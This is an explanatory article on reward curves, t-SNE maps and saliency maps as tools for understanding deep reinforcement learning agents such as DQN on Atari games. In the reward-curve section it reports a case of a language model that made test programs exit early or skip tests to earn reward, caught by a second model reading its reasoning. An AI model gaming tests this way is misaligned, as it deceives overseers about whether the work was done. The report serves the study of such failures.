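# Reward curves, t-SNE maps and saliency maps as tools for understanding deep reinforcement learning agents

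## What are the three tools, and what would it mean to understand an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent repeatedly observes a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. In deep reinforcement learning, the action is chosen by a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training changes a little at a time. The designers choose the reward and the training method, but they don't write the strategy. What the agent has learned is stored in the weights, and nobody can work it out by reading them one by one.

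Researchers who want to know what an agent has learned have therefore mostly looked at pictures. Three kinds are common: the curve of the agent's score during training, a two-dimensional map of the network's internal activity, and heat maps that mark which parts of the input affect the output.

### An agent that plays Breakout

In the Atari 2600 game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, scoring points for each brick the ball destroys. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, asked how anyone could learn this game from only the pixels, the controls and the score, without knowing how balls and walls behave. Their team at Google DeepMind had built a program that does this, the deep Q-network (DQN). With the same network design and training settings for 49 Atari games, DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods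 on 43 of them. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and destroyed them from there.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained a small neural network to play Breakout. They shrank each screen to a grey image of 80 by 80 pixels, which gives the network 6,400 brightness values as input. Four layers detect local patterns in the image. Next, a layer of 256 units combines these patterns with information from earlier frames, and a last layer turns the units' values into the outputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every screen.

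Carrying over information from earlier screens matters because a single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. A simpler remedy is frame stacking, in which the designer feeds the network the last few screens together (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). This works well for showing the ball's direction, but it leaves out anything that happened before those screens.

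The rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into a probability for each action, is its policy. In Breakout there are four actions: left, right, launch the ball, do nothing. The aim of training is a policy that collects a high return, meaning the total reward from some moment onward. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from step t as

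Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number above 0 and at most 1. Greydanus and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a brick that breaks 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a brick that breaks at once.

Nobody knows the return in advance, so the network learns to predict it. This prediction is called a value estimate, and it can be either a state value or a Q-value. A state value, V, is the return the agent can expect from the current screen if it keeps playing as it does now. A Q-value is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action, such as "left", and then keeps playing the same way.

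DQN learns Q-values and has no separate policy. The network outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. During training it also makes occasional random moves, so that it tries actions its current estimates would never lead it to choose. Suppose the network gives "left" a Q-value of 3.0. The agent moves left, a brick breaks for a reward of 1, and the best Q-value on the next screen is 2.5. The target for "left" is then 1 + 0.99 × 2.5, or about 3.5, and training adjusts the weights to raise the estimate from 3.0 towards that target.

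An actor-critic agent, the kind that Greydanus and colleagues studied, has separate outputs for choosing actions and estimating value. The actor, or policy, gives each action a raw score called a logit, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become roughly 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. The critic outputs a single number, the state value, which estimates the return from that state. If the critic estimated a return of 3.0 and the agent then collected 3.6, training makes the action it took more likely. If the return was lower than estimated, training makes that action less likely. Mnih and colleagues typically let both outputs share every layer except the last.

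The difference affects what there is to explain. Explaining a DQN's choice means explaining why its predicted return for one action was higher than for the others. Adding 1 to all four Q-values would change every output but none of the agent's decisions. With an actor-critic agent, there are two things to explain, its choice of action and the return it predicts, and the same activations are used to compute both.

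### Where each tool looks

A reward curve plots the agent's average return against the amount of training. Computing it requires only the agent's scores, not access to the network's internals. Almost every paper that introduces a new agent includes one.

To make a t-SNE map, a researcher records the activations of a hidden layer for thousands of screens. The t-SNE algorithm then places each screen as a dot on a flat page and tries to keep screens with similar activations close together. Researchers use the map to study the network's internal representation, meaning which situations the network treats as similar.

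A saliency map is a heat map laid over one input, such as a single Breakout screen. Bright areas mark the pixels to which the network's output is most sensitive. Each map describes the link between input and output for one decision.

Researchers trying to explain agents have studied saliency maps more than the other two tools. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers, none later than 2024, by what they set out to explain. It includes 32 works on saliency maps, all of which explain single actions. Three works visually study a network's internal representation to try to explain a whole policy, and two more plot measurements such as the overall reward. The survey counts papers about explanation, so it leaves out the thousands of reward curves that only report a score.

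### The claim of 2018

Greydanus and colleagues opened their paper by listing t-SNE maps, Jacobian saliency maps and reward curves as the existing ways to visualise agents, and they criticised all three. (A Jacobian saliency map uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes.) They called these tools "difficult for non-experts to interpret" because the reader has to understand expert concepts such as embeddings, which are placements of complicated data as points in a space. They added that "other tools, such as reward curves" treat the agent as a black box and so explain little of its internal decision making.

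Taken literally, this lists reward curves among the tools that non-experts cannot read and also uses them as the example of the other tools. The first complaint more likely concerns only t-SNE and gradient saliency, since people can read a rising score without knowing what an embedding is. But it is unclear whether the authors thought reward curves were easy for lay people to read, so later readers can quote the text either way.

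In the 2017 workshop version of the paper, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues wrote that the same three tools generally "sacrifice interpretability for explanatory power or vice versa". The 2018 version criticizes each tool separately and no longer claims this trade-off, though it still mentions striking a balance. If the trade-off is real, a new tool can only strike a better balance between the two. If the old tools merely had separate faults, a new one might avoid them all. The researchers' candidate was a saliency method that blurs one small patch of the screen at a time and measures how much the output changes.

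Neither version tested the complaint. The paper's survey of 31 students compared videos of agents with and without its own saliency maps, and no student saw a t-SNE map or a reward curve. The view that non-experts would find the older tools hard is a sensible expert opinion, but it could be wrong.

The phrase "black box" is ambiguous too. Greydanus and colleagues also applied it to a 2016 study by Tom Zahavy and colleagues, who had made t-SNE maps of a DQN's activations and built a simplified model of its play. Greydanus and colleagues objected that this model describes the policy from outside and leaves out how the screen influences each decision. But activations are internal to the network, so a tool can use internal data and still not explain why the agent moved the paddle left.

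### Two yardsticks

The first yardstick is insight, or how much a tool shows about what inside the network drives the agent's decisions, counting only findings that hold up under intervention. An intervention is a deliberate change to the game, the input or the network to test whether a supposed cause has its supposed effect.

Suppose someone concludes from a picture that a network playing Breakout detects the tunnel in the wall and steers the ball towards it. The network may instead have learned to return the ball at an angle that usually scores well, with the tunnel as a by-product. Both would look the same on screen. To tell them apart, a researcher can edit the game so that the gap closes or moves to the other side, and watch where the paddle sends the ball. If nothing changes, the first explanation was wrong. A tool has high insight if the explanations people draw from it mostly pass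 tests like this.

Another way to measure insight is to plant a known difference between agents and check whether the tool finds it. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the Atari screen that encoded a strong expert agent's move, and trained agents to predict the expert's choices. Control agents went through the same training with random hints. After three million frames, all of the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. Saliency maps did reveal the difference. A planted cue is an easy case, though, because it sits in a fixed place and carries the whole answer, and few real strategies depend on such a simple cue.

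The second yardstick is accessibility, meaning how well people without machine-learning training can use a tool to answer questions about an agent correctly. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that when researchers test explanations on people at all, they tend to ask whether the explanation felt clear or satisfying. Such ratings record opinions, and they may shift with the wording of the question and with who answers it. Gyevnar and Towers want tasks with right answers instead, and several of their tasks would be easy to adapt to Breakout.

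The simplest test is to show people a screen and ask what the agent will do next. This is easy to run, but with four actions a guesser is right a quarter of the time, and anyone who can see the ball will do better than that without any tool. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group that answers the same questions unaided. Next-action questions are also of little use for an agent whose plan unfolds over hundreds of moves. For that, the researcher can train several agents on different rewards (one for breaking bricks, say, and one for losing the ball as fast as possible) and ask people to pick out which goal a given agent has. This takes more work because all those agents have to be trained. A third test is to ask which change to the screen would make the agent choose a different action. It comes closest to measuring insight as well, since the correct answer is found by changing the screen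 and seeing what the agent does. Gyevnar and Towers add the time people take to answer, which is easy to record but very noisy.

These tasks are suitable for judging only some tools. A display that printed the agent's next move, for example, would score perfectly on the first task without explaining anything. Gyevnar and Towers also point out that an explanation that helps a researcher find a fault may not help a member of the public decide how far to trust the agent.

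### Why a clear picture can be wrong

The two yardsticks can disagree, and the worst case is a picture that is easy to read but leads to a false conclusion. All three tools leave out most of what happened. A reward curve reduces thousands of decisions to an average of the reward the designer specified. Murphy notes that an agent can maximise a badly specified reward and still not do what its designer wanted, and its curve would look excellent. A t-SNE map reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that the output is sensitive to, but not what the network does with that information. People fill these gaps without noticing, usually by assuming the agent acted for the reason they would have had.

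Greydanus and colleagues changed their minds about how their agent played Pong, a simple game of table tennis, after looking at its saliency maps. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they had concluded that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball came towards the agent, the saliency maps were bright around its own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even at the ball. The researchers now thought the agent had found an exact sequence of moves that works because this opponent behaves predictably. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted, meaning that its skill would not carry over to a different opponent.

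The second reading is better informed than the first, but it is also an inference from a picture. The method blurs the ball only in the current frame, and this network keeps information from earlier frames, so a dark patch over the ball might mean only that the ball's path was already in the network's memory. If the overfitting explanation is right, the winning shot should start to fail when the opponent's movements are changed slightly, but the paper does not report that experiment.

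## What does a reward curve show, and what does it hide?

A rising reward curve is easy to read, but it depends on choices that the plot rarely shows, so two researchers can draw quite different curves for the same agent.

### From episodes to a line

An episode is one attempt at the task, such as a game of Breakout from the first ball to the last. Luck affects the return of any single episode, so researchers average the returns of many episodes at regular intervals during training and plot the averages as a line.

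A reward curve takes the least computation to produce when it uses the episodes the agent plays while it learns, but those include random exploratory moves, and the network keeps changing throughout. The alternative is to pause training, hold the weights fixed and let the agent play separate test episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) ties the choice to the agent's purpose. Every reward during training counts if the agent has to learn while it is in use, including rewards from its poor early play, but if training is only a way to get a finished policy, that policy's score is the one that matters.

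*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), the paper behind DQN's Atari results, plots scores from test episodes run separately from training. Its curves follow the agent through 200 stretches of training, or epochs, in the shooting games Space Invaders and Seaquest. Each point is the average score per game over 520,000 frames of play, with the agent making a random move 5 per cent of the time, compared with at least 10 per cent during training. The final comparison with a human tester used another evaluation, of 30 games lasting up to five minutes each, from varied starting positions. So "DQN's score on Seaquest" could mean at least three different numbers, taken from training, the test curve or the final evaluation.

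The curve also measures something slightly different from what the agent learned to maximise. To use the same settings for every game, Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards during training, so that any gain counted as 1 and any loss as −1. A 10-point target and a 200-point one therefore gave the agent the same reward, but the curve shows the real score. Training also discounts later rewards, while the reported score counts them at full weight. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) asks researchers to state both discount factors, and also points out that software defaults differ. Some popular code libraries end a training episode whenever the player loses a life, and others wait until the game is over. This setting can change a DQN's curve a great deal, and many users leave it at the default.

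Smoothing also hides how much an agent's score varies from one checkpoint (a saved version of the network) to the next. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports that, over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, the score of a typical DQN seed had a standard deviation of between 5 and 21 points, depending on the task and the variant. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints makes the curve easier to read and the final number more stable. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar by scoring each seed on the last 10 per cent of its training. After averaging, an agent that swings between excellent and very poor scores looks the same as one that is steadily mediocre.

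Reporting the best point on a reward curve is misleading, because noise can inflate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) shows this with DER and CURL, two algorithms that aim to learn Atari games from about two hours of play. CURL's published score relied on a maximum and was higher than DER's. Scored the same way, DER did far better than CURL.

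### Why predicted value can rise while play gets worse

Mnih and colleagues paired each score curve with a plot of the average Q-value that the network predicted for a set of screens that stayed fixed throughout training. The luck of individual games therefore doesn't affect this second curve. They presented both curves as signs of stable learning. But the Q-value curve averages the network's own predictions, so it can rise either because the agent plays better or because those predictions have become too high.

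Scores run into the thousands, while the predicted values stay below about 11 because they estimate clipped, discounted rewards. If no step can earn more than 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the return can never exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so an average prediction above 100 must be too high. Below 100, a reader can't tell from the curve alone whether the predictions are too high.

The inflation comes from DQN's training targets, which use the highest Q-value on the next screen. Suppose all four Breakout actions on the next screen are really worth 2.5, and the network estimates them at 2.9, 2.6, 2.3 and 2.2. The estimates are exactly right on average, but the target uses the highest one, so it is about 0.4 too high. Training then pulls the estimate for the earlier screen up towards that target, and this estimate goes into the target for the screen before it.

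van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that this is no accident of the example. Take a screen where all m actions have the same true value, and suppose the errors in the estimates average out to zero and have a mean square of C. The highest estimate then exceeds the truth by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the example that minimum is 0.16, and the actual excess is 0.4. Typical cases are worse than the minimum, and they get worse with more actions. If the errors are random and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.6 for four actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of the full Atari joystick.

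"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" tested whether DQN overestimates values in practice by training it on six games with six seeds each and comparing its predicted values with the discounted return that the trained agents collected. Without bias, the two would meet at the end of training, but DQN's predictions consistently ended up much higher. The paper reports some overestimation in all 49 games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the predictions shot up while the scores fell, so anyone who saw only the value curve would have thought the agent was improving.

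Overestimation doesn't always do damage. DQN plays Pong perfectly while slightly overestimating its returns, since an agent that overrates every action equally still picks the right one. To test whether overestimation did damage in Asterix, Double DQN changed one step of DQN's training. The current network picks the best next action, but an older copy of the network supplies its value. An action that the current network overrates by chance is less likely to be overrated by the copy as well. The predicted returns came much closer to the actual returns, and the scores in the two games stopped collapsing. The Asterix score rose from 70 to 180 per cent, on a scale where random play is 0 and the human tester is 100 per cent. Because only that step changed, this is good evidence that overestimation had caused the collapse. Training curves rarely contribute to an explanation that survives an intervention,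 and here it took two curves and a second algorithm.

More accurate predictions do not always bring better play. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN overestimates too, in every Atari game they tested except Montezuma's Revenge. Their method trains two sets of Q-values, using each to check the other. It reduced the overestimation in 42 of 57 games and raised the overall score by 31 per cent. When they put the two sets in separate networks, the overestimation fell further, but the gain in score shrank to 23 per cent.

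### When is the gap between two curves real?

A paper that introduces a new algorithm usually plots its reward curve above that of an older one. The gap might come from the algorithm or from the random seeds. Henderson and colleagues trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with the same code and settings, changing only the seed. They then split the agents into two groups of five and plotted each group's average curve. The curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, meaning that a difference this large should almost never arise by chance.

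That p-value deserves some suspicion, because ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, some of which will look very uneven, and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. Still, the experiment shows that an average of five seeds can mislead. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

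The reward curve also depends on how the algorithm is coded. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of the TRPO algorithm with the same settings on HalfCheetah and got average final returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

Suppose a researcher trains one agent with eight seeds and gets final scores of 10, 12, 13, 16, 17, 22, 24 and 86. The mean is 25, and seven of the eight runs score below it. The median is 16.5. The interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest (13, 16, 17 and 22), is 17.

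Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean. When an algorithm plays many games, they put the scores on a common scale, pool the runs from all the games, and average the middle half. They prefer this to the mean, which a few outliers can dominate, and to the median, which takes more runs to estimate precisely and could stay the same even if the algorithm scored zero on nearly half the games.

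The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, so it would still be 17 if the 86 were 860. That is usually what one wants, but if the eighth agent had discovered Breakout's tunnel and the other seven had not, the mean would leave out the most interesting score in the data. That score would matter to anyone who plans to train eight agents and keep the best. Someone who can train only one agent should worry about the 10 and the 12, which the interquartile mean also leaves out. To show the whole spread, Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the fraction of runs that beat each possible score, which in the example is five in eight for a score of 15 and one in eight for a score of 50.

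The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate how far these averages would move with eight new seeds. A computer draws eight scores at random from the original eight, with repeats allowed, calculates the average, and does this thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. In the example, about 34 per cent of the draws miss the 86, so their mean cannot be higher than 24. Another 20 per cent contain it twice and have a mean of about 34. The interval around the mean therefore mostly reflects how often the one lucky seed is drawn. When there are many games, the computer redraws the runs within each game, which statisticians call a stratified bootstrap.

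Resampling cannot make up for too few training runs. Agarwal and colleagues tested how much this matters by training five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drawing small sets of those runs as if each set were a separate study. The stratified intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. Medians were so unstable that firm conclusions needed 50 to 100 runs. The researchers also inflated an algorithm's scores to see how many runs it took to detect the improvement. With medians, it took 25 runs to detect a 25 per cent improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10 per cent one. The interquartile mean needed far fewer. When they reanalysed published results on Procgen, a set of 16 games, they found that several algorithms presented as improvements had only a 50 to 70 per cent chance of outperforming the older method on a given game.

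These recommendations have caught on unevenly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". *CIG* (2026) uses five seeds with interquartile means and stratified bootstrap intervals, and describes this as the accepted way in the community. *XQCfD* (2026) does much the same with ten seeds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) first used three seeds and later nine, dropping the two best and two worst at each point on the curve. But *RL-IF* (2026) commits to only "at least 3 random seeds" with standard errors. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes 5 to 20 runs as standard and still counts reproducibility as a serious concern.

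Studies use few seeds mostly because runs take so long. A single run in the study by Nagarajan and colleagues took two to three and a half days on a graphics processor, and they ran five seeds on each of 57 games for every variant. Small tasks allow better experiments. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses 50 seeds and compares variants in pairs of runs that start from the same random state. For experiments with this many runs, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends checking the distribution of scores before choosing a type of interval, with the bootstrap as the default.

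Researchers must still choose which games to average over. Castro, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, compared DQN with Rainbow, a later agent that combines several improvements to DQN, and found that the choice of games could dramatically change their ranking. He now recommends tuning an algorithm on one set of games, testing it on another, and looking at the results for each game instead of a single total.

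An average reward curve can also have a different shape from every individual agent's curve. If ten agents each play Breakout badly until they discover the tunnel and then play very well, but discover it at different times, their average climbs smoothly. A reader would conclude that the agents improve little by little, but their separate curves show sudden jumps.

### A good score for the wrong reason

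Even when a reward curve fairly averages many seeds, it can mislead about what the agent has learned. Henderson and colleagues give an example from Swimmer, a simulated robot that has to propel itself through a liquid. An agent can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without learning to swim. The four algorithms they compared averaged between 31 and 214, so that return looks respectable, and the curve would show steady learning. Videos showed the flailing, and Henderson and colleagues advise researchers to publish videos alongside returns.

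A more common problem is memorisation. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on fixed sets of mazes and tested them on new mazes from the same generator. Agents that all earned the best possible reward in training performed drastically differently on the new mazes. Researchers often add randomness to a game, such as varied starting positions, to stop agents from memorising it. Zhang and colleagues found that these methods do not reliably prevent or detect memorisation.

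DQN's Atari results may show the same thing. With up to 30 idle moves at the start of each game, its median score over 49 games was 93.5 per cent of the human tester's. Van Hasselt and colleagues also report a median of 47.5 per cent when games began from positions that a human expert had reached. Games in that test could last longer, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but a fall by about half suggests that DQN's skill depended partly on familiar openings.

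Memorising agents fail in an obvious way, by playing badly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a less obvious failure, in which the agents still played well. They were trained on CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels, where the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level, and the agents learned to jump over the obstacles, avoid the enemies and get there. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they ran to the end of the level and often ignored the coin on the way.

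During training, "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned exactly the same reward, so no reward curve from training could have told them apart, however many seeds it averaged. The agent's failure is called goal misgeneralisation, meaning that its skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues something there that the designer did not intend. A second curve, drawn from levels with the coin moved, would show that something was wrong but not what, because an agent that had merely become clumsy would lose reward too. The researchers had to watch the agents to see the difference. They also found that putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, which supports the explanation that the coin's fixed position was the cause.

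Sometimes the reward itself is flawed. This matters most for large language models, which companies now train with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from training at OpenAI. A model had to write code that passed a series of tests. It learned to make the program exit before all the tests had run, and to trigger an error that made the testing software skip them. Both tricks earned the reward for a solved problem. A second model, which read the first one's written reasoning, flagged the cheating. The reward could not reveal it because skipped tests counted as successes.

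Small models do this too. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models on one or a few graphics processors, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest large models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, a high reward is more trustworthy on average, but the curve still doesn't show which high rewards were earned without cheating.

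A reward curve gives little insight into how an agent makes decisions. The agents with hint pixels in the previous section scored in the same range as the others but chose their moves differently, and agents with equal scores can also respond to different parts of the screen.

Researchers still have good reasons to draw reward curves. A curve takes almost no extra work, since training produces the scores anyway. It works for any agent, whether the policy is a neural network, a lookup table or handwritten rules. It is also the only one of the three tools that measures success. A t-SNE map or saliency map of a weak agent can look as orderly as one of a strong agent. The experiments in this section also used scores to test explanations. Zhang and colleagues compared returns on old and new mazes, and van Hasselt and colleagues compared returns with and without a change to the training target.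 A score measured after an intervention can be strong evidence about an agent, but the usual training curve is weak evidence because it involves no intervention.

### Splitting the reward into named parts

Rewards can explain more when their parts are kept separate. Most designers build a reward from several parts, such as points for progress and penalties for crashes, and then train the agent on the sum. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a network that predicts a separate Q-value for each part and each action. The agent chooses the action with the highest total Q-value across the parts.

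Take a version of Breakout with one reward for breaking bricks and a penalty for losing the ball. On some screen, the network might predict the following:

| Action | Bricks | Lost ball | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.4 | −0.3 | 3.1 |
| Right | 4.0 | −1.4 | 2.6 |
| Left minus right | −0.6 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

The agent moves left because it expects to lose 0.6 in bricks but save 1.1 by keeping the ball, as the bottom row shows. An ordinary DQN would output only the two totals. With ten parts instead of two, the bottom row becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues reduce it to the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here, that set contains only the 1.1 from keeping the ball.

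The training needs one precaution. The target for each part is that part's reward plus its discounted Q-value on the next screen, and all the parts have to use the same next action, the one with the highest total:

Q_c(s, a) is trained towards r_c + γ·Q_c(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest sum of Q_c(s′, a) over all parts c.

If each part instead used the action with the highest value for that part, the brick value would describe an agent that chased bricks and ignored the ball, and the ball value would describe an agent that did the opposite. Their sum would then not be the value of any policy.

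This explains more than a reward curve can, because it shows the trade-offs behind single decisions. But it explains them only in terms of the reward parts that the designer chose. The table above doesn't show how the network recognises that the ball is in danger. The CoinRun agents had a single reward, for the coin, so there would have been nothing to split. The parts are also predictions, and they tend to come out too high, as DQN's ordinary Q-values do. If the network overrates the bricks more for one action than for another, the explanation will contain the same error that distorts the agent's choice. Researchers can check for this as van Hasselt and colleagues did, by comparing each part's prediction with the return that the agent then collects from it. User tests have examined whether the tables help people without training in machine learning.

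In a simpler version that needs no change to the network, the researcher logs each part of the reward separately and plots a curve for each. Verma recommends this, together with an audit of what the model is doing, as the first check when the reward goes up and the test results go down. If the total is rising because the model has found one easy part to exploit, that part's curve will climb while the others stay flat or fall.

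## How is a t-SNE map of an agent's network made, and what has it revealed?

A t-SNE map starts from the activations of one hidden layer, usually the last one before the outputs. In DQN that layer has 512 units, so each game state, which consists of the last four screens, produces 512 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space, where two states lie close together if the layer responds to them in nearly the same way.

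The t-SNE algorithm (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) turns these points into dots on a flat page. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced it as a general tool for data with many dimensions. On 6,000 images of handwritten digits, t-SNE separated the ten digits almost perfectly without using the labels.

### From distances to neighbours

The algorithm begins by replacing distances with probabilities. Imagine that each point picks another point at random as its neighbour, and that closer points are likelier picks. The probability that point i picks point j is

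p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points and the sum runs over every point k except i. The bandwidth, σᵢ, controls how quickly the probability falls with distance.

Suppose point i has only three other points around it, at distances 1, 2 and 5:

| Distance | exp(−d²/2) | Probability, bandwidth 1 | Probability, bandwidth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
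| 1 | 0.607 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.0000037 | 0.000005 | 0.03 |

The farthest point is five times as far away as the nearest. With a bandwidth of 1, it is about 163,000 times less likely to be picked. With a bandwidth of 2, its chance of being picked is small but not negligible.

Perplexity is the effective number of neighbours a point has. It equals 2 to the power H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. If ten points were equally likely and all others impossible, the perplexity would be 10. In the example, it is about 1.6 with bandwidth 1 and 2.2 with bandwidth 2.

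The user chooses a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm searches for the bandwidth that produces it at each point. Points in dense regions get a small bandwidth and isolated points a large one, so every point has roughly the same number of neighbours. The algorithm then averages each pair's similarities in the two directions, setting pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n points. This gives each pair a single similarity and ensures that even an outlier affects the layout.

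### Arranging the dots

The computer scatters the dots at random near the centre of the page, then moves them until their similarities on the page match the original ones as well as possible. It measures similarity on the page with a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + D²ᵢⱼ)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + D²ₖₗ)⁻¹

Here D is the distance between two dots, and the sum runs over all pairs. The curve 1/(1 + D²) is a form of Student's t-distribution, which is the "t" in t-SNE. It has a heavy tail, meaning it falls off much more slowly with distance than the exponential formula does.

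t-SNE uses a heavy-tailed distribution for the map because a page has less room than a high-dimensional space. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only 4. Points at a moderate distance therefore have far less space on the page than in the original, and a method that kept their distances would squash everything into the middle. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem.

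The three neighbours show how the heavy tail helps. If the nearest dot is at distance 1 on the page, reproducing the ratios between the probabilities for bandwidth 1 requires the second dot to be at distance 2.8 and the third at about 570. If the page also used an exponential formula, distances of 1.6 and 3.6 would be enough. Real maps never stretch a gap to 570, because matching such a tiny probability brings almost no benefit, but the stretching still opens up white space between groups.

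The mismatch that the algorithm reduces is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE gives much more priority to keeping neighbours together than to keeping unrelated points apart, because the total it minimises penalises separated neighbours more heavily. If two close neighbours have a similarity of p = 0.01 in the original data but only q = 0.0001 in the map, they add 0.046 to the total, using natural logarithms. If the numbers are swapped, so that the map puts two unrelated points side by side, the pair's own term is −0.0005. This second error raises the total only indirectly, because all the q values must sum to 1 and similarity given to the wrong pair is missing from the right ones.

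To improve the map, the computer repeatedly shifts every dot a little in the direction that lowers C. The slope of C for dot i is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + D²ᵢⱼ)⁻¹

where yᵢ is the dot's position. Each pair behaves like two dots joined by a spring. If they are more similar in the original than on the page (p above q), the spring pulls them together, and if they are less similar it pushes them apart. The layout settles when the pulls and pushes balance.

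The dots start in random positions, so two halves of a natural group may begin on opposite sides of the page with other dots in between. Early exaggeration helps the halves meet. For the first 50 of their 1,000 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p by 4, which strengthened the pulls. The dots gathered into tight clumps with empty space around them, and the clumps could then move past each other. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, give 12 as today's standard factor. They also prove that for some kinds of data, the map that scores best on t-SNE's objective can be useless.

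The formulas use only the distances between dots, so a rotated or mirrored map is as good as the original, and the axes have no meaning. Colours don't affect the layout because researchers add them afterwards.

### DQN's map of Space Invaders

Mnih and colleagues included a t-SNE map of a Space Invaders agent in their 2015 paper on DQN. In the game, the player shoots at rows of descending aliens from behind orange bunkers, and a new wave arrives when the screen is clear. They let the trained agent play for two hours, recorded the network's last hidden layer for every state, and ran t-SNE on the recordings. They coloured each state's dot by the value the network gave that state, from dark blue for low to dark red for high, and printed the screens for a selection of dots.

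As the researchers expected, states that look alike mostly landed close together on the map. They were more interested in neighbouring screens that look different but have similar expected rewards. Some of these came from near the end of a wave and differed in what was left of the bunkers. Mnih and colleagues' explanation is that the bunkers hardly matter by then. They also noticed that the network gave high values to both full and nearly empty screens, and lower values to those in between. They attributed this to the agent having learned that clearing a screen brings a new wave of targets.

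Part of this pattern follows from the design of the network. DQN computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the 512 activations in its last hidden layer, so states with nearly identical activations must have nearly identical values. But very different activations can also add up to the same value, so neighbours that look different are evidence that this layer discards some visual detail. The explanation offered for this is an interpretation of a few chosen screens. One test would be to erase the bunkers late in a wave and check whether the activations and the agent's moves stay the same, but the paper doesn't report that.

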